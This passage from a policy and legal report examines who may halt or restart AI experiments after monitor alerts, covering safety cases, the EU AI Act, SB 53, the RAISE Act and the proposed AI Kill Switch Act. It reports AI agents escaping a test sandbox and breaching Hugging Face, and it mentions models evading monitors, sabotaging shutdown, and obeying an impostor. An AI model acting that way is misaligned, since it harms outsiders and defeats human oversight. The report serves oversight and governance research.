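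Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes paperwork that confirms a decision already made. Restarts are especially prone to this because the company has usually decided it wants to resume the run before anyone starts writing the safety case. Feakins and colleagues cite a related criticism by Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. The dissent report could help with both problems if its author doesn't work for the director.

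Another objection is that some AI safety cases present a claim and evidence without an argument connecting them. In the hacking test, the claim might be that the agents can't do serious harm outside the sandbox, and the evidence might be that a team of attackers found no way out. Whoever writes the safety case still has to explain why those attackers would have found any route the agents could find, perhaps because the attackers used a stronger model and had more time. The writer should also explain what protects outsiders if the attackers missed a route, such as a monitor and an automatic stop that staff have tested together.

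Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into rigid standards, since a good case changes as engineers learn more. A company can revise its case whenever it learns something and still meet the demand for fixed restart criteria, provided it keeps the criterion for a particular restart unchanged while the tests are running. If the tests show that the criterion was wrong, the reviewers can write a new one, explain the change and run the tests again before the experiment resumes.

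## What the law says about stopping and overriding

AI companies write their own rules on halting and restarting experiments, and can change them. The best-known legal rule on the subject is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

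Article 14 adds a check for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities.

### Why Article 14 rarely applies to experiments

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the high-risk category covers certain regulated products and their safety components, plus systems intended for use in eight sensitive areas, such as education and the courts. An AI agent doesn't necessarily fall into this category. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

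Article 2 exempts most experiments anyway. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, or to systems that exist solely for scientific research. The hacking test and most training runs would therefore fall outside it. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act defines it as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. That definition weakens any argument that a test loses its exemption once the agents escape, because nobody intended OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

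Internal use is less clear. A company can put a system into service by supplying it for its own use in the EU, so a model that employees use for daily work may not be exempt. Article 14 would still apply only if the system were high-risk.

### Whether Article 14 would support the director

Article 14 protects a person's power to overrule a machine. A director who wants to continue an experiment could call the monitor's alert an "output" and claim the right to disregard it.

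Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the director little support for overruling the monitor, even if the monitor counts as a high-risk system. The article gives the power to overrule to the people assigned to oversee the system, who may not include the director. Its stated purpose is reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not keeping a project on schedule. It also requires the supplier to make overruling possible, but that doesn't make every decision to overrule lawful.

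If the model under test were the high-risk system, the alert would count against the director. Article 26 requires an organisation using such a system to suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. A credible alert could be such a reason.

Article 14 would still be a poor template for a company's own rules because it warns about automation bias but not about the opposite mistake, which Perez calls algorithm aversion. People make this mistake when they overrule a machine even though it is right.

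The two-person check would be an even worse model. Requiring two people to agree before acting on a face match makes sense because acting could mean arresting the wrong person. With a monitor, the same rule would require two people to confirm an alert before anyone stopped the run, so more real breaches would continue. A company that wants a two-person rule should require two people to agree before a run continues after an alert.

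### Rules for training and internal use

The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, already apply. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, a company that doesn't find a model's risks acceptable must keep it off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it. Perez points out that the company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable. These measures also concern a model's availability to customers, not whether a training run should stop.

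Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this duty begins when a model goes on the market. OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the July breach, so the duty may not have applied.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Both laws set a 24-hour deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Otherwise, the deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law gives anyone the power to halt a model or specifies what officials should do with a report.

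| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary, but the duties behind it apply | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Means of halting a run | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
| Who may order a halt | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Dismissed alerts | Reportable only as part of a serious incident | Reportable only as part of a critical safety incident | Same as California |
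| Employees | The EU's general whistleblower rules apply | Protection for safety staff who report certain dangers | No protection specific to AI |

None of the three specifically requires a company to record that someone dismissed an alert. OpenAI's June alert would probably not have been reportable in California either. SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert controls or monitoring, unless it does so in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. That exception might not apply here, because a hacking test is arguably not designed to make a model evade its developer's own controls. But to be reportable, the behaviour would also have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage.

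SB 53 could affect halting decisions indirectly. A large developer must publish a safety framework, and California can seek a civil penalty if the company doesn't follow it. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to document why a model's remaining risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that justification. If an alert correctly showed that one of those conditions had occurred and the director continued the experiment anyway, OpenAI might have broken its framework. However, the framework mainly covers released models, and it covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

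Penalties for breaking a published promise also give companies a reason to promise less. A company whose framework set a strict 30-minute deadline would risk a penalty whenever a team missed it, while one that promised only to respond "as appropriate" would face much less legal risk without necessarily running safer experiments.

SB 53 forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give their officers and directors quarterly reports from it. According to Perez, Connecticut introduced similar protection in October 2026.

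But this rule protects people who report a danger, so it may not protect a responder who only stops a run. The danger must also be catastrophic, and the $50 million breach in the earlier example would fall far short of the $1 billion threshold.

### Federal plans

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI. It recommends internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee, but Perez found nothing in it about halting a system.

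The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would go much further. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that large developers would have to maintain the ability to cut off users, reduce a model's computing power, disable individual capabilities or shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after certain incidents, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

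The bill was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, but it probably would not have covered the incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies only to systems offered to outsiders, and only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents in the July break-in were in a structured test and ran largely on an unreleased model.

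On 26 November the bill was still in a House committee. Ted Lieu, one of its two sponsors, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast also reports that one of the bill's sponsors released a summary in November under which states could keep stronger protections, but that no matching bill text had followed.

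### What existing laws leave open

Perez objects that the AI Act requires a stop button but doesn't specify who may order its use or on what evidence. The Act also doesn't specify what happens if a stop fails, comes too late or turns out to be unjustified.

A survey of forty AI laws, standards and company policies found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to, but no rule specifies which agency should act. The survey didn't cover Illinois's SB 315, so it doesn't show whether that measure requires a means of halting.

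Older safety laws can be much more precise. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. A similar law for AI experiments could let any engineer recommend a halt and let the responder order one.

Aviation law also covers restarts. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after the plane's second fatal crash and before investigators had established the cause. The regulator lifted the ban in November 2020 and specified the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez found no AI law that specifies who may restart a halted system or what evidence they need.

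Clearer authority wouldn't be enough for AI agents. Perez had two AI models classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI, and in about 80% of them nothing had stopped the system. In 632 incidents, a stop was possible but something necessary was missing, mostly legal authority. For systems that act autonomously, however, technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases.

These figures are rough. When Perez checked 24 cases where both models had agreed, he overruled them in five. The incidents also concern AI in general, including driverless vehicles and robots, so they show little about experiments inside an AI company.

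### A proposed law of stopping

Perez proposes requiring everyone who controls a point where an agent can be stopped to maintain a way to stop it there. These points include the model, the tools it uses, the servers, the chips and the power supply. The companies would agree on a plan before anyone deployed the agent, because no single company controls all of these points.

A government agency could then order the companies that run the infrastructure to interrupt an agent when necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. Each order would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other users, set conditions for resuming and expire after a short time unless renewed. Affected companies could seek a prompt review. Outside evaluators would also have a legal right to inspect models, tests and safety cases, and to get answers from the supervising authority.

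Because some stops will fail, Perez would also limit in advance the damage an agent can do. The law could require a delay before certain payments or deletions become final, and require organisations to keep copies of essential records where no agent can reach them.

For an experiment inside one company, the right of inspection would probably help most, because an evaluator could find out whether staff were dismissing true alerts. The emergency power would help less. In July, agents took 26 minutes to obtain and share Hugging Face's credentials, and a government agency could hardly have issued an order in that time.

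Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar objection to the AI Kill Switch Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks such a law is very unlikely to let the government deal immediately with a cyber intrusion. He also warns that companies may do only what the law requires instead of competing on safety. That could happen, but a legal duty to test automatic stops might also have revealed, before the September escape, that OpenAI's would fail.

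Governments can also stop the wrong thing. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't restore full access until 1 July. The government had cited a way around the models' safeguards that Anthropic considered narrow and already known. Perez sees the episode as a reason to create a proper procedure, but a critic could see it as a reason to give the government less power. His proposal would let companies challenge an order, but it doesn't settle who would pay for an unjustified one.

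When more people can stop a system, impostors have more people to imitate. In one case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator privileges. Perez would therefore require a system outside the agent's control to verify who is giving the order.

Naming one person as the decider carries a different risk, that the person may take the blame without having real control. Perez borrows the term "liability sponge" for someone in this position. A responder who can recommend a halt but not order it could easily become a liability sponge.

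### How a court might judge an override

An outsider harmed by an escaped agent could sue for negligence. They would generally have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. Employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the company would be more likely to pay than the director. Courts often limit claims for purely financial losses. The details vary by country and US state.

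One American test of reasonable care closely resembles the earlier rule for halting. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by its size (*L*). On his test, failing to take the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

In the hacking test, a halt would cost $200,000 and prevent an average of $3.2 million in harm, so continuing would look negligent. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically and rarely have such figures, though a detailed override record would supply some of them.

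The record could help either the company or the claimant. In the worked example, the low estimate of added harm, the restrictions on the agents and the independent approval would suggest reasonable care. But the record would also prove that the company knew the alert was true and that the responder had objected. If a court decided that staff should have estimated the risk as five times higher, the company's own figures would support the claimant.

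A careless override doesn't make a company liable unless the claimant also shows that the override caused the harm. OpenAI could argue, for example, that halting its test in June would not by itself have protected Hugging Face. A claimant could reply that a reasonable company would have used the halt to look for other routes out.

### Why fear of liability can silence a monitor

A company that expects its records to be used in court may create fewer of them. It could raise the monitor's thresholds, remove advice to halt from the alerts, or settle difficult cases by telephone. Staff would also have another reason to record a true alert as false, because an honest mistake looks better than a risk they knowingly accepted. Each of these would make it harder for the company to learn from its overrides.

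Failing to record why an alert was overruled has legal risks too. If the monitor's log shows an alert at 2 a.m. and an experiment that continued until morning, with no reason recorded, a court might infer that nobody had considered the danger. A company that destroys relevant records when it expects a lawsuit can also face penalties. After the July break-in, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena, according to The Next Web.

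Lawmakers can make it less risky for companies to keep candid records by limiting how others may use them. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Connecticut plans a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which independent organisations will check whether AI models meet safety standards. Perez explains that people can use the results in certain private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but the state can't use them to enforce its laws. A similar rule for override records would encourage companies to keep them without depriving injured people of evidence, though companies would still fear private lawsuits.

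A court could also presume that an override with no recorded reasons was unreasonable unless the company proved otherwise. It would judge a recorded override by what staff could have known at the time. A careful company would then usually gain more than it risked by writing down its reasons. The presumption would also have to cover switching off or weakening a monitor, because otherwise a company could avoid it by preventing alerts.
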